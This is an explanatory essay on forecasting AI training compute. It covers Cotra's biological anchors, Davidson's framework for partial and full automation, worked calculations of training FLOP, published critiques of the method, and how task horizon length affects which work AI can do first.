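# Biological anchors and partial automation: estimating the training compute at which AI can do some, most or all cognitive tasks

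## Compute, cognitive tasks and automation thresholds

The biological anchors method estimates how much computation it would take to train an artificial intelligence that matches human abilities. It starts from biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs, because the brain is the only known system with those abilities. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used six such quantities to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI ("TAI"), meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

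Cotra's estimates concern a single threshold. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, replaced it with a range. AI that can do a fifth of the cognitive work in the economy should take less compute to train than AI that can do all of it, and his best guess was 10,000 times less. The width of the range affects how long the world would have AI that can do much of human work but not all of it. If that period is short, there would be little time to notice warning signs or to study systems that resemble the more dangerous ones to come. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

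### Training a model and running it

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, but developers of modern AI mostly train a model through a huge amount of trial and error. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's lay summary of Cotra's method, gives the example of speech recognition. The model receives a recording, guesses the words and then receives the right answer. Each round adjusts the model's internal settings slightly so that it does better on similar cases, and after millions of rounds it transcribes reliably. A bigger model takes more compute to train because each try involves more arithmetic. Training also takes more compute when each try is longer, so a million attempts at an hour-long task take far more than a million attempts at telling a cat from a dog.

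A model is trained once, and whoever holds it can then run as many copies as the available chips allow. Each copy uses computation for as long as it works. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is given as a total in FLOP, while the compute needed to run a copy is given as a rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

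GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took on the order of 1e23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) to train. PaLM, a 2022 Google model, took about 2.5e24 FLOP, according to a visual guide to Cotra's work from Epoch AI, an institute that researches AI trends. That is roughly one order of magnitude (OOM), or factor of ten, above GPT-3. Davidson's median estimate for AI that can do every cognitive task is 1e36 FLOP with 2020 methods, about 13 OOMs above GPT-3.

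A scale measured in OOMs is logarithmic, so each step multiplies the quantity by ten. The midpoint between 1e30 and 1e34 is therefore 1e32, even though 1e32 is only 1% of 1e34. Such a scale suits anything that grows by a steady percentage. If the largest training run grows tenfold every two years, every OOM takes two years to cross. The absolute increase still gets larger with each step. Going from 1e35 to 1e36 adds nine times as much computation as the whole 1e35 run.

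### Effective compute

The estimates combine progress in chips and algorithms into one number, *effective compute*. Suppose a laboratory triples its stock of chips, and in the same year its researchers find algorithms that reach the same result with half the FLOP. Its effective compute has grown sixfold, so it can now train models that would have required six times its old compute with the old algorithms.

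The number needs a base year, and for both Cotra and Davidson that year is 2020. An effective compute of 1e30 FLOP means a training run as good as one of 1e30 actual FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. For the largest training run at any time,

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms relative to 2020.

Effective compute is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson uses round numbers as an example, with spending growing at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%, all continuously compounded. Effective compute then grows at 110%, which multiplies it by about three each year, or a little under half an OOM. At that pace, it takes about 13 years to grow from 1e30 to 1e36.

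Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of the three terms to estimate. Researchers usually measure it by how many fewer FLOP a newer method needs to reach the same score on a test. Cotra relied heavily on one such study, which found a 44-fold gain in image recognition between 2012 and the end of the decade. Nobody can make this measurement for an ability that no model yet has. Davidson reports that most measurements in particular domains show efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he follows Cotra in assuming that it doubles only every 2.5 years for the algorithms that would train human-level AI. He says that assuming faster progress would bring full automation forward by two to five years. Any claim that the world has reached some level of effective compute therefore includes a guess about how far gains on today's tests carry over to harder work.

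### Cognitive tasks and their weights

The meaning of "AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks" depends on what the tasks are and how much each counts. Davidson calls a task cognitive if someone could in principle do it remotely, or if the human brain does it. This includes nearly all office work and much manual work. When a plumber fixes a leak, for example, seeing and hearing the leak, choosing a plan and deciding from second to second what to do with the wrench are all cognitive, and only moving the wrench is not. Davidson defines tasks at the lowest level of subtasks so that he doesn't have to account for AI that can do only part of one.

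He weights each task by what people earned while doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = earnings from time spent on that task ÷ earnings from all work.

In an invented economy, two people each work 40 hours a week. A bookkeeper on $20 an hour spends 20 hours on data entry and 20 advising clients. A lawyer on $60 an hour spends 10 hours on data entry and 30 drafting contracts. Data entry accounts for $1,000 of the $3,200 they earn, so its weight is about 31%, although it takes up 37.5% of their hours. For the real economy, Davidson starts from a world output of about $100 trillion a year, roughly half of which goes to labour, so 1% of cognitive tasks is worth about $500 billion a year and 20% about $10 trillion. He acknowledges that these figures are rough, since much paid work has a physical part that they do not exclude.

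Davidson fixes the weights at 2020 because work that machines take over tends to lose its share of income, and people move into new tasks. The drawback of a fixed list is that machines can do a high share of it while people still have a good deal of work. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson observes that machines may have since taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near doing all of them.

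### Performing a task and automating it

AI can *readily perform* a task, in Davidson's sense, if organisations would profit from making the engineering and workflow changes needed for AI to do it in practice, and could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority. For example, a model might be able to write a good presentation, but only from a plan in a special format. If a firm would need years of reorganisation to produce plans in that format, the model cannot readily perform the task.

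AI can *readily automate* a task only if it can perform the task and there is enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does it. If a model could perform half of all cognitive tasks but the world's chips could run only one copy of it, it would automate almost nothing.

The importance of this second requirement depends on how much compute it took to train the model. Davidson's best guess is that one copy of an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 1e16 FLOP/s with 2020 algorithms. A training run of 1e36 FLOP spread over four months, or about 1e7 seconds, uses 1e29 FLOP/s. The same chips could then run about ten trillion copies, which matches Davidson's figure. If training took only 1e28 FLOP, the chips could run just 100,000 copies, far too few to replace the world's workforce. The two milestones therefore nearly coincide if training requirements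 are high, but a shortage of chips for running copies could delay automation if they are low.

Davidson focuses less on price. He cites rental rates of about $1 an hour for a chip that does 1e14 FLOP/s. At that rate, matching a standard estimate of the brain's computation (1e15 FLOP/s) would cost about $10 an hour, and he expects that to fall. He acknowledges that the first AI to do some valuable task might be very expensive to run.

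Both terms describe what AI *could* do. Regulation, caution and ordinary delays might keep AI out of workplaces for years after it could readily automate the work there, so the share of tasks it could automate can be much larger than the share whose automation is visible in employment or output.

### Thresholds on the compute axis

Each task has an *automation threshold*, the effective training compute at which AI becomes able to do it. Davidson illustrates this with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, a landscape that slowly floods as compute rises. Arithmetic and chess are already under water, while science and art are on high ground. If the area of land for each task matches the task's economic weight, the flooded fraction is the share of tasks that AI can perform, and so measures partial automation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can readily perform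 about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, arrives when the last peak is flooded.

The thresholds differ because different things are hard for AI and for people. Tasks with plentiful training data should be automated early, as should tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to produce. Tasks that tolerate few mistakes, such as driving, should be automated later than tasks where errors matter less, such as drafting emails.

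Three hypothetical examples show how to get dates from compute thresholds and growth in training compute. The threshold is 1e28 effective FLOP for checking invoices, 1e30 for drafting contracts and 1e34 for directing a research project. The largest training run is at 1e26 today and grows by half an order of magnitude a year. The table gives the number of years until AI can do each task, along with two variations.

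| Thresholds (effective FLOP) | Years until each is reached | Years from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| 1e28, 1e30, 1e34 | 4, 8, 16 | 12 |
| All 100 times higher: 1e30, 1e32, 1e36 | 8, 12, 20 | 12 |
| Same highest, closer together: 1e32, 1e33, 1e34 | 12, 14, 16 | 4 |

Raising every threshold by the same factor delays automation but doesn't change how long the transition takes. Narrowing the spread of the thresholds while keeping the highest one fixed shortens the transition from twelve years to four, with the same end date. The end date stays the same only because compute and algorithms are assumed to improve at a constant pace. If AI that does some of the work of research speeds up that improvement, as Davidson expects, the spread affects the end date too.

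The thresholds are also not sharp, because a model can often make up for a smaller training run by using more compute on each problem. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thinks such trade-offs could lower the training compute needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, possibly more.

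### The compute-centric assumption

This framework assumes that every task has a threshold of training compute above which AI can do it. Davidson explicitly assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, if experts had a few years to experiment and design the training run. Better algorithms only lower the amount required. The framework leaves out the possibility that some tasks can't be automated at any scale without a new idea.

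Epoch AI's guide gives several reasons for focusing on compute. Many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to use them. Performance has also improved fairly predictably as training runs have grown. Finally, compute has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. This last reason is a matter of convenience. The history is better evidence of compute's importance, but it shows only that a lack of compute often held AI back in the past, not that more compute is all the remaining tasks require.

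Critics of Cotra's method often argue that trial-and-error training will never produce some kinds of human reasoning, however large the model. Karnofsky replies that these critics have not described "true" reasoning well enough to predict which tasks will be hard for AI. He adds that even if breakthroughs are necessary, researchers with decades and plenty of money may well make them. The second point seems right, but it supports the forecast dates more than the assumption that enough compute would suffice with 2020 methods. If a task needed a new idea, its compute threshold under those methods would be infinite, and the share of tasks that AI can do would stall below 100% until someone had the idea, and then perhaps jump. Cotra's approach does allow some probability that no amount of compute would have been enough.

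A more practical worry, which Karnofsky grants, is that it may be prohibitively difficult to set up training so that a model gets a huge number of attempts at the task that matters. For example, a model learning to make business decisions might need a million records of how a company fared in the year after a decision, and more chips would not supply them. Davidson lists data and training environments among the things his model leaves out, and notes that the supply of high-quality data is not already doubling every one to three years. He suggests that a fuller framework might define the gap between partial and full automation in data as well as FLOP, so that more of either could help close it.

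## Cotra's 2020 estimate: training compute from six biological quantities

Setting aside the supply of data, Cotra made six estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, ranging from about 1e27 to 1e41 FLOP. The range is wide partly because it isn't obvious how much computation went into producing the human brain. Epoch AI explains that the figure depends on when the brain's "training" began, which could be at birth or with the first animals that had neurons. Cotra weighted each estimate by how plausible she found it.

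### The compute to run a brain-like model

Four of the six estimates start from the computation that a brain-like model would use while running. Joseph Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated the brain's computation in a 2020 report, partly by counting the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 1e13 to 2e15 signals a second.

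It is much less clear how many FLOP a computer needs to reproduce the effect of one signal. If the computer needs one FLOP, the brain does the equivalent of 1e13 to 2e15 FLOP/s. If it needs 100, because the chemistry inside the synapse matters, the top of the range rises to 2e17. Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. Cotra used 1e15 as her central figure.

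Cotra adjusted the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s to account for how much worse than the brain a design from 2020 was likely to be. Without this adjustment, a forecaster would have got the same answer in 1980 as in 2020, despite forty years of research on algorithms. Human inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times more energy than their natural counterparts. On the other hand, AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, used about as much computation as a bee's brain, and she thought the two were about equally sophisticated. A useful model could also do without some of the abilities that evolution gave people. She weighed these considerations by judgment and raised the brain figure by one OOM, to 1e16 FLOP/s, with several OOMs of uncertainty on either side.

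The unit here is FLOP per *subjective second*, the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model a subjective second is the time it takes to read three or four words. Running the model a thousand times faster would take a thousand times as many FLOP/s, but the same number of FLOP per subjective second.

### The size of the model

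The next quantity is the number of parameters, the settings that training adjusts. It matters because models with more parameters need more data. In most neural networks, each parameter accounts for between 1 and 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input (a forward pass). Cotra expected a transformative model to need 0.1 to 10 forward passes a second. The firing rate of synapses suggests the lower part of this range. A language model that kept up with human speech and reading would need a few passes a second, and one that matched human reaction times (100 to 250 milliseconds) would need four to ten.

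Together, these ranges imply 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would have 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. Cotra expected researchers to favour designs with fewer parameters because they need less data. She therefore chose a ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter, somewhat above the middle of the range on a log scale. That gives 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and more than a thousand times GPT-3's parameter count.

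### The training formula

For the neural-network and genome anchors, Cotra calculates training compute as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where

- F is the FLOP that the model uses per subjective second;
- H is the *effective horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds that pass before one training example gives useful feedback;
- P is the number of parameters;
- K and α are constants that determine how many training examples a model of a given size needs.

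F × H is therefore the cost of one example, and K × P^α is the number of examples.

Cotra set K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8. Learning theory suggests an α of 1, which means that a model ten times bigger needs ten times as many examples. Experiments had given values from about 0.4 to 1.4. With α at 0.8, a model ten times bigger needs about 6.3 times as many examples. It also uses ten times as much computation on each one, so training it takes about 63 times as many FLOP. If the brain estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s is one OOM too high, the training estimate is therefore nearly two OOMs too high.

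The calculation for a horizon of one subjective year, or about 3.2e7 seconds, goes as follows.

1. P^α = (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 3.8e11.
2. K × P^α ≈ 1,700 × 3.8e11 ≈ 6.5e14 examples.
3. F × H ≈ 1e16 × 3.2e7 = 3.2e23 FLOP per example.
4. Training FLOP ≈ 3.2e23 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e38.

The model would train on about 650 trillion examples, each a year long. Cotra's own median for this case is about 1e38 FLOP, half as much.

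The gap is wider at shorter horizons. With H at 32 seconds, the formula gives about 2e32 FLOP, but Cotra's median is 1e31. With H at 8.8 hours, the formula gives 2e35 and her median is 3e34. She applied the formula to whole probability distributions for the inputs, so her medians can differ from a calculation that uses only the central values. The largest difference, about twentyfold, is small compared with the uncertainty in H.

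### Three neural-network anchors

H was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She considered everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, a range of about eight OOMs, and each OOM in H adds one OOM to the training compute. She split the range into three cases. The short-horizon case runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium-horizon case from 17 minutes to a week and a half, and the long-horizon case from a week and a half to 32 years. Their central values are the 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year used above.

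Cotra argued for long horizons partly because AI systems need far more experience than people to learn a skill. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft to reach a level that professional players reach in a few years. A single model that transformed the economy would have to learn unfamiliar jobs or research fields about as quickly as a person does. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand, and expected them to train a model to become a good learner, which is called *meta-learning*. Evolution seems to have done something similar with animals, over generations that typically lasted months or years. If it takes that long to tell which of two learners is better, each training example has to be that long too.

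She also saw several ways round this. People can judge individual steps without waiting for the final outcome. Developers can break a long decision into short pieces of reasoning and train the model on those. Skills a model learns on short problems may carry over to longer ones, as the rules of addition do to longer numbers. Cotra thought some mixture of these would probably shorten horizons by two or three OOMs, from months to hours or days, so she considered the medium-horizon case the most likely of the six anchors. Horizons differ between kinds of work, which is one reason to expect AI to manage some tasks with much less training compute than others.

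The idea behind H is hard to test. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that forecasters can't use it in practice to estimate the compute for transformative AI. Horizon length is difficult to measure accurately, and developers can save compute in ways the formula leaves out, such as training a model on easy tasks before harder ones. This is a serious problem for the three neural-network anchors, because H accounts for nearly all of the difference between them.

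### The genome anchor

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to specify every connection in the brain. Evolution searched over compact genomes that code for large brains, and perhaps researchers could do something similar. For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the runtime of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second but cut the number of parameters to 7.5e8, one for each byte of the genome. She set the horizon between one and 32 years because evolution got its feedback from whole lives. The median is about 3e33 FLOP, well below the long-horizon case, because a model with fewer parameters needs far fewer examples.

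She doubted that anyone could build such a model soon. Ordinary networks do at most about 100 FLOP per parameter in each pass, and this one would do millions. To design it, researchers would probably have to understand how genes direct brain growth, or invent something equally good. She found the anchor more plausible as a guess about ordinary networks. On that reading, the genome indicates how much a model has to learn from very long examples, and the model learns everything else from short ones.

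Cotra had some evidence against both versions. She estimated the compute needed to train a model that learns a new video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed an hour-long horizon and a model with 3e9 parameters that runs on 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, which is between the figures for a bee's brain and a mouse's. The standard formula gives about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices, so it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. If the number of training examples depended only on the size of a mouse's genome, training would cost $2–3 million. Researchers had tried to build models that learn new skills this way and had made little progress, which suggests that this estimate is too low.

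A more basic objection is that the genome does not contain all of a person's abilities. People learn a great deal after birth and store it in their synapses. On this view, the genome corresponds to a network's architecture and learning algorithm, and the synapses to its parameters. A parameter count based on the genome would therefore leave out most of what an adult knows.

### The lifetime anchor

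Cotra based the lifetime anchor on the computation one brain does while growing up. Over about 32 years, or 1e9 seconds, a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s does 1e24 FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar.

Cotra did not think machines could learn as efficiently as people, even if a human lifetime was the right comparison. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and GPT-3 was still far less useful than a person in nearly every job. Evolution may also give babies a good deal to start with, such as a sense of what faces look like or how objects move. Finally, training a model is more like manufacturing something than running it, and human inventions tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than nature's equivalents. Cotra "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the lifetime estimate by 1,000, which puts the median at 1e27 FLOP.

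She still considered the anchor unlikely. It would hold only if a model much smaller than the brain were enough, with feedback every few seconds, or if researchers found a way to train big models on far less data than existing trends suggest. It would also mean that companies had overlooked an enormous opportunity. A training run of 1e27 FLOP would have cost about $10 billion at her 2020 prices, and her distribution gave a fair chance that far less compute would be enough.

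### The evolution anchor

At the other extreme, Cotra added up the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that have lived since neurons appeared, about 600 million years ago, or roughly 1e16 seconds. For most of that time, the typical animal with neurons was tiny, so she used nematode worms to represent them all. About 1e21 nematodes are alive at any moment, and if each does 1e4 FLOP/s, together they do 1e25 FLOP/s. Today's roughly seven billion humans do nearly as much, 7e24 FLOP/s, but the human population has been this large too briefly to add much to the total. Multiplying 1e25 FLOP/s by 1e16 seconds gives 1e41 FLOP.

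A developer who needed this much compute would be doing no better than evolution did from a primitive starting point. Cotra thought developers could probably do better. Natural populations grow as large as their habitats can support, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, and researchers could design less noisy ones. Existing AI also seemed to be well ahead of evolution's pace. By this count, AlphaStar's entire training used about as much compute as a hundredth of a second of evolution, but AlphaStar was clearly more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

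Cotra still left the median at 1e41, partly because the total might be too low. It leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and simulating the DNA of very simple animals might take more computation than simulating their nerves.

### Weights and the update against low values

Cotra arrived at the following estimates and weights.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
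| Lifetime | 1e27, raised to 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The weights are judgments, and Cotra described how far she thought a reasonable person could differ from hers. She put 90% on the evolution anchor's compute, or less, being enough. She could see a case for 75%, but not for 50% or lower. Her figure for the long-horizon anchor's compute, or less, was 80%, and she could see someone going as low as about a third. That change alone would make the median date much later.

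Cotra raised the lifetime median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP because nobody had yet built a transformative model. AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If a run of that size, or one a few orders of magnitude larger, could have transformed the economy, some company would probably have paid for it. She therefore ruled out all values below 1e23 and reduced the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller reductions closer to 1e27. This removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime distribution, 10% from the short-horizon distribution and less than 5% from each of the others.

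This adjustment is reasonable but one-sided. It treats AI's limited economic impact in 2020 as evidence against very low compute requirements, but AI's rapid progress should also count as evidence against very high ones. It would be a little surprising for a model as capable as GPT-3 to appear when the required training run was still fifteen OOMs away. Cotra's cut-off also depends on companies recognising a good investment, and in 2020 few had tried spending even $100 million on a single model.

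### From compute to a date

To turn the compute requirements into dates, Cotra estimated how much effective compute the largest training run would use in each future year. The chance that someone can afford to train a transformative model by a given year is the share of her distribution of compute requirements that lies below that year's estimate.

Cotra's projection starts in 2025 with a $1 billion training run and a price of 4e17 FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI lists her growth rates: spending doubles every two years, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and the compute requirement halves every two to three years as algorithms improve. She capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP, based on projects such as the Manhattan Project. The table below simplifies her projection by keeping growth rates constant until spending reaches the limit. It assumes that the requirement halves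 every 2.5 years from 2020 and that the US economy grows 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020.

| Year | Spending on the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Algorithmic gain since 2020 | Effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4e17 | 4× | 1.6e27 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4e18 | 64× | 1.3e31 |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 1e20 | 1,000× | 4.6e34 |

In this version, the largest run passes the short-horizon median around 2035 and the medium-horizon median around 2045. Effective compute grows by about 0.4 OOMs a year at first, but by only about 0.25 once spending can grow no faster than the economy. Cotra's own trends flatten gradually before they reach their limits, so the same growth takes several years longer in her model.

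Her full calculation gives about an 8% chance that someone could afford the training run before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year is 2052. She assumed that transformative AI does not arrive this century if the compute requirement is higher than every anchor, which partly explains why the last figure is not higher.

The median year estimates when the required compute becomes affordable, and transformative AI could come earlier or later. Cotra thought her probabilities for the near term were probably too high, because regulation or other unforeseen obstacles could cause delays. She thought those for later decades were probably too low, because researchers would have time to find cheaper methods than scaling up those of 2020. She guessed that these effects roughly cancelled and rounded her median to 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible, and by 2022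 she had moved hers to 2040.

### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, rejected the whole method in a 2021 dialogue called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation in such different ways that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. In his view, the computation a machine needs depends on how well people understand the problem. With enough insight it might need far less than the brain, and with too little it might need more than anyone could supply. If he is right, adding an order of magnitude or widening a distribution does not improve the estimate, because the number being adjusted is unrelated to the computation AGI will need.

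Yudkowsky also expected researchers to move on from the methods of 2020. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first, so AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's median either way. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors* and returned to it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), where he compares such a shift to the invention of the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could by 1920.

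Alexander finds that no such shift had happened by 2026. Progress had come mostly from more computation and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed. But he thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, because existing methods produced results faster than Cotra had forecast. Some critics say there was a shift in 2024, when developers began to get large gains by letting models use more computation on each problem. Those gains are real, but they don't obviously make the framework useless, since extra computation at runtime can partly substitute for training compute.

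Holden Karnofsky, who relied heavily on Cotra's work, defended it in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He says most of Yudkowsky's criticism targets assumptions Cotra doesn't make, both about how people will develop transformative AI and about how closely its arrival must follow her compute estimates. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful for setting bounds on timelines.

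The case for treating Cotra's estimate as an upper bound is fairly good. Training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI. If that would work with a certain amount of computation, any cleverer approach should need less, so the date when the brute-force approach becomes affordable is a rough latest date for AI. Yudkowsky could accept this argument, since he expected AI to come sooner. The bound isn't strict, because Cotra assigned a 10% probability to requirements above every anchor, and because developers might lack the data or the will to do the training. Since the bound doesn't show how much earlier AI might come, it supports the median of 2052 much less than the broader claim that transformative AI is likely this century.

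Cotra had one rough check on the scale of her estimates. If they are about right, the best models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and well short of mice. If the true requirement were ten orders of magnitude higher, those models should have been far less capable than a fruit fly, and if it were ten orders of magnitude lower, they should have matched primates. Neither seemed true to her. It is hard to say what it means for a language model to be smarter than a bee, so this check could catch only very large errors. But it is some evidence against the view that brain computation and AI capability are unrelated.

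### Kidneys, leaves and chips

David Schneider-Joseph made a more specific objection in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422* (2026). He questioned how Cotra adjusted for 2020 designs being worse than the brain. Her comparison of human inventions with nature had suggested a penalty of about 2.5 OOMs, which she reduced to one OOM after weighing other considerations. The comparison included dialysis machines and kidneys, solar panels and leaves, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these have little to do with the state of machine-learning algorithms in 2020, so the same comparison made twenty years earlier or later would have given much the same answer.

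The adjustment was supposed to tie the estimate to 2020, and Cotra's forecast lowers the requirement for every year of algorithmic progress after that date. If the adjustment would have been the same in 2000, it is unclear why the count of years should start in 2020. At her rate of progress, starting twenty years earlier would lower the requirement at any given date by a factor of 256, and starting twenty years later would raise it by the same factor.

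The objection applies to only part of the estimate. The comparison between AlphaStar and a bee does depend on the algorithms of the time, and so do the ratio of computation to parameters and the constants K and α, which come from the networks of the late 2010s. Still, the penalty affects both the model's runtime and its size, so changing it by one OOM changes the training requirement by about 1.8 OOMs, or roughly five to seven years at the growth rates above.

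### How much depends on the anchors

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist thought the anchors were largely a distraction. As Alexander describes his argument, Cotra's model added little to the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, people will eventually be able to afford almost any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. In the simplified table above, effective compute rises by about 7.5 OOMs between 2025 and 2045. Spending accounts for 2.6 of these, and chip prices and algorithms for 2.4 each. If chip prices didn't fall, the largest run in 2045 would reach about 2e32 effective FLOP, which is above the short-horizon median but less than a hundredth of the medium-horizon one.

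Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that working out what follows from them is still useful, which seems fair. But Nostalgebraist also argued more broadly that a long, complicated model can depend on one or two numbers that received little attention. He mentioned Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress as another example. Cotra had said she spent less time on it than on any other main input, and her rate later turned out to be much too slow.

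By contrast, Alexander finds that the choice of anchors hardly mattered. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the result. Cotra's weights make this almost inevitable. The three lowest anchors have 35% of the weight between them, as do the two highest together with the 10% reserved for even higher requirements. The overall median therefore falls close to the middle of the medium-horizon anchor's range. Changing the evolution anchor from 1e41 to 1e51 would not move the median much.

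Critics of this defence say that averaging estimates reduces error only if they are noisy measurements of the same thing, like repeated readings from a thermometer. Cotra's anchors are rival theories, they argue, and the average of wrong theories can be wrong by any amount. They also think that if a method produces estimates based on nematodes, its more sensible-looking results deserve less trust, even if the odd ones happen to cancel. The second complaint is a little harsh, since Cotra gave reasons to doubt both extremes and gave them a combined weight of only 15%. The first seems right. The cancellation shows that the nematode-based estimate did not determine the date, but it provides no evidence that 3e34 FLOP is the right order of magnitude.

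It also applies only to the median. In the simplified calculation, the largest training run in 2030 has about 1.5e29 effective FLOP, which is above the median for the lifetime anchor and below the medians for all the others. Most of Cotra's 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 must therefore come from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Using only the medium-horizon anchor would give a similar median date but a much smaller chance before 2030.

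## Task length in Cotra's model: why some work should need less training compute

Cotra treated the three neural-network anchors as alternative guesses about the effective horizon length H of a single transformative model. But H varies between kinds of work, so her formula can also describe partial automation.

Suppose two tasks need equally large models, but one gives useful feedback after 30 seconds and the other after 30 days. Training compute is proportional to H, so the slower task takes 86,400 times as much compute to learn, almost five OOMs more. If effective compute grows by half an OOM a year, AI learns the slower task about ten years later. The gap is wider if the quick task also needs a smaller model.

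H is the amount of data a model must process to tell whether a small change to its settings improved or worsened its performance, according to the definition that AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes from Cotra's report. A task that takes little time can still have a long horizon if luck largely decides the result or if the cases that matter are rare. For example, a model might check a bank transfer for fraud in a second, but if only one transfer in 10,000 is fraudulent, it has to check thousands before it learns much about catching fraud.

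### Work with quick feedback

In 2020, Cotra thought models trained on short-horizon problems could probably automate, or make much more efficient, more than 5% of the economically valuable work people did. One of her examples was customer service. Developers would first train a language model on internet text, then train it to predict what human representatives said in recorded calls. The model would answer live calls through speech software, with a person ready to step in. Customers and supervisors would rate its answers, and the developers would use the ratings to keep improving it.

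A call with a customer usually lasts a few minutes, so a horizon of a few minutes would be a cautious estimate. Cotra expected the true horizon to be much shorter. A large part of the training goes into learning to produce sensible English, where the model gets feedback on almost every word, and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

Code completion was already in use. TabNine, a 2019 program trained on about two million files from the code-sharing site GitHub, predicted what a programmer would type next. Developers could improve such models with other quick signals, such as whether the code runs and passes its tests. Cotra also listed copy-editing, finding citations, summarising papers, booking appointments and factory jobs such as painting or tying knots. All these tasks divide into short, fairly repetitive pieces, and developers can collect examples of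 them or simulate them for training.

The 5% is a judgment rather than a count of tasks. Cotra also allowed that some of these models might cost too much to train or be impractical for other reasons. Her short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP is for a transformative model on the scale of the brain, so training a model to check grammar or book a restaurant should take far less compute.

### A model that learns new games

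Cotra's estimate for a model that learns a new video game at human speed shows how much a long horizon can add to training compute. Her inputs are 3e9 parameters, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and a one-hour horizon, and the calculation goes as follows.

1. P^α = (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 3.8e7.
2. K × P^α ≈ 1,700 × 3.8e7 ≈ 6.5e10 examples.
3. F × H = 1e11 × 3,600 = 3.6e14 FLOP per example.
4. Training FLOP ≈ 3.6e14 × 6.5e10 ≈ 2.3e25.

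This agrees with Cotra's figure of 2e25 FLOP, which is correct for 3e9 parameters. The formula printed in her report mistakenly uses 1e11 as the number of parameters, which would give about 4e26 FLOP.

If the same model could get useful feedback after one second, training would take 6.5e21 FLOP and cost about $65,000 instead of $200 million. The model would be the same size and train on the same number of examples, but each example would be 3,600 times shorter.

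### Combining short and long skills

Most work mixes skills with different horizons. A player of a strategy game uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game and an overall strategy once. Cotra described three views of how such a mixture affects the compute needed for training, and they imply very different gaps between partial and full automation.

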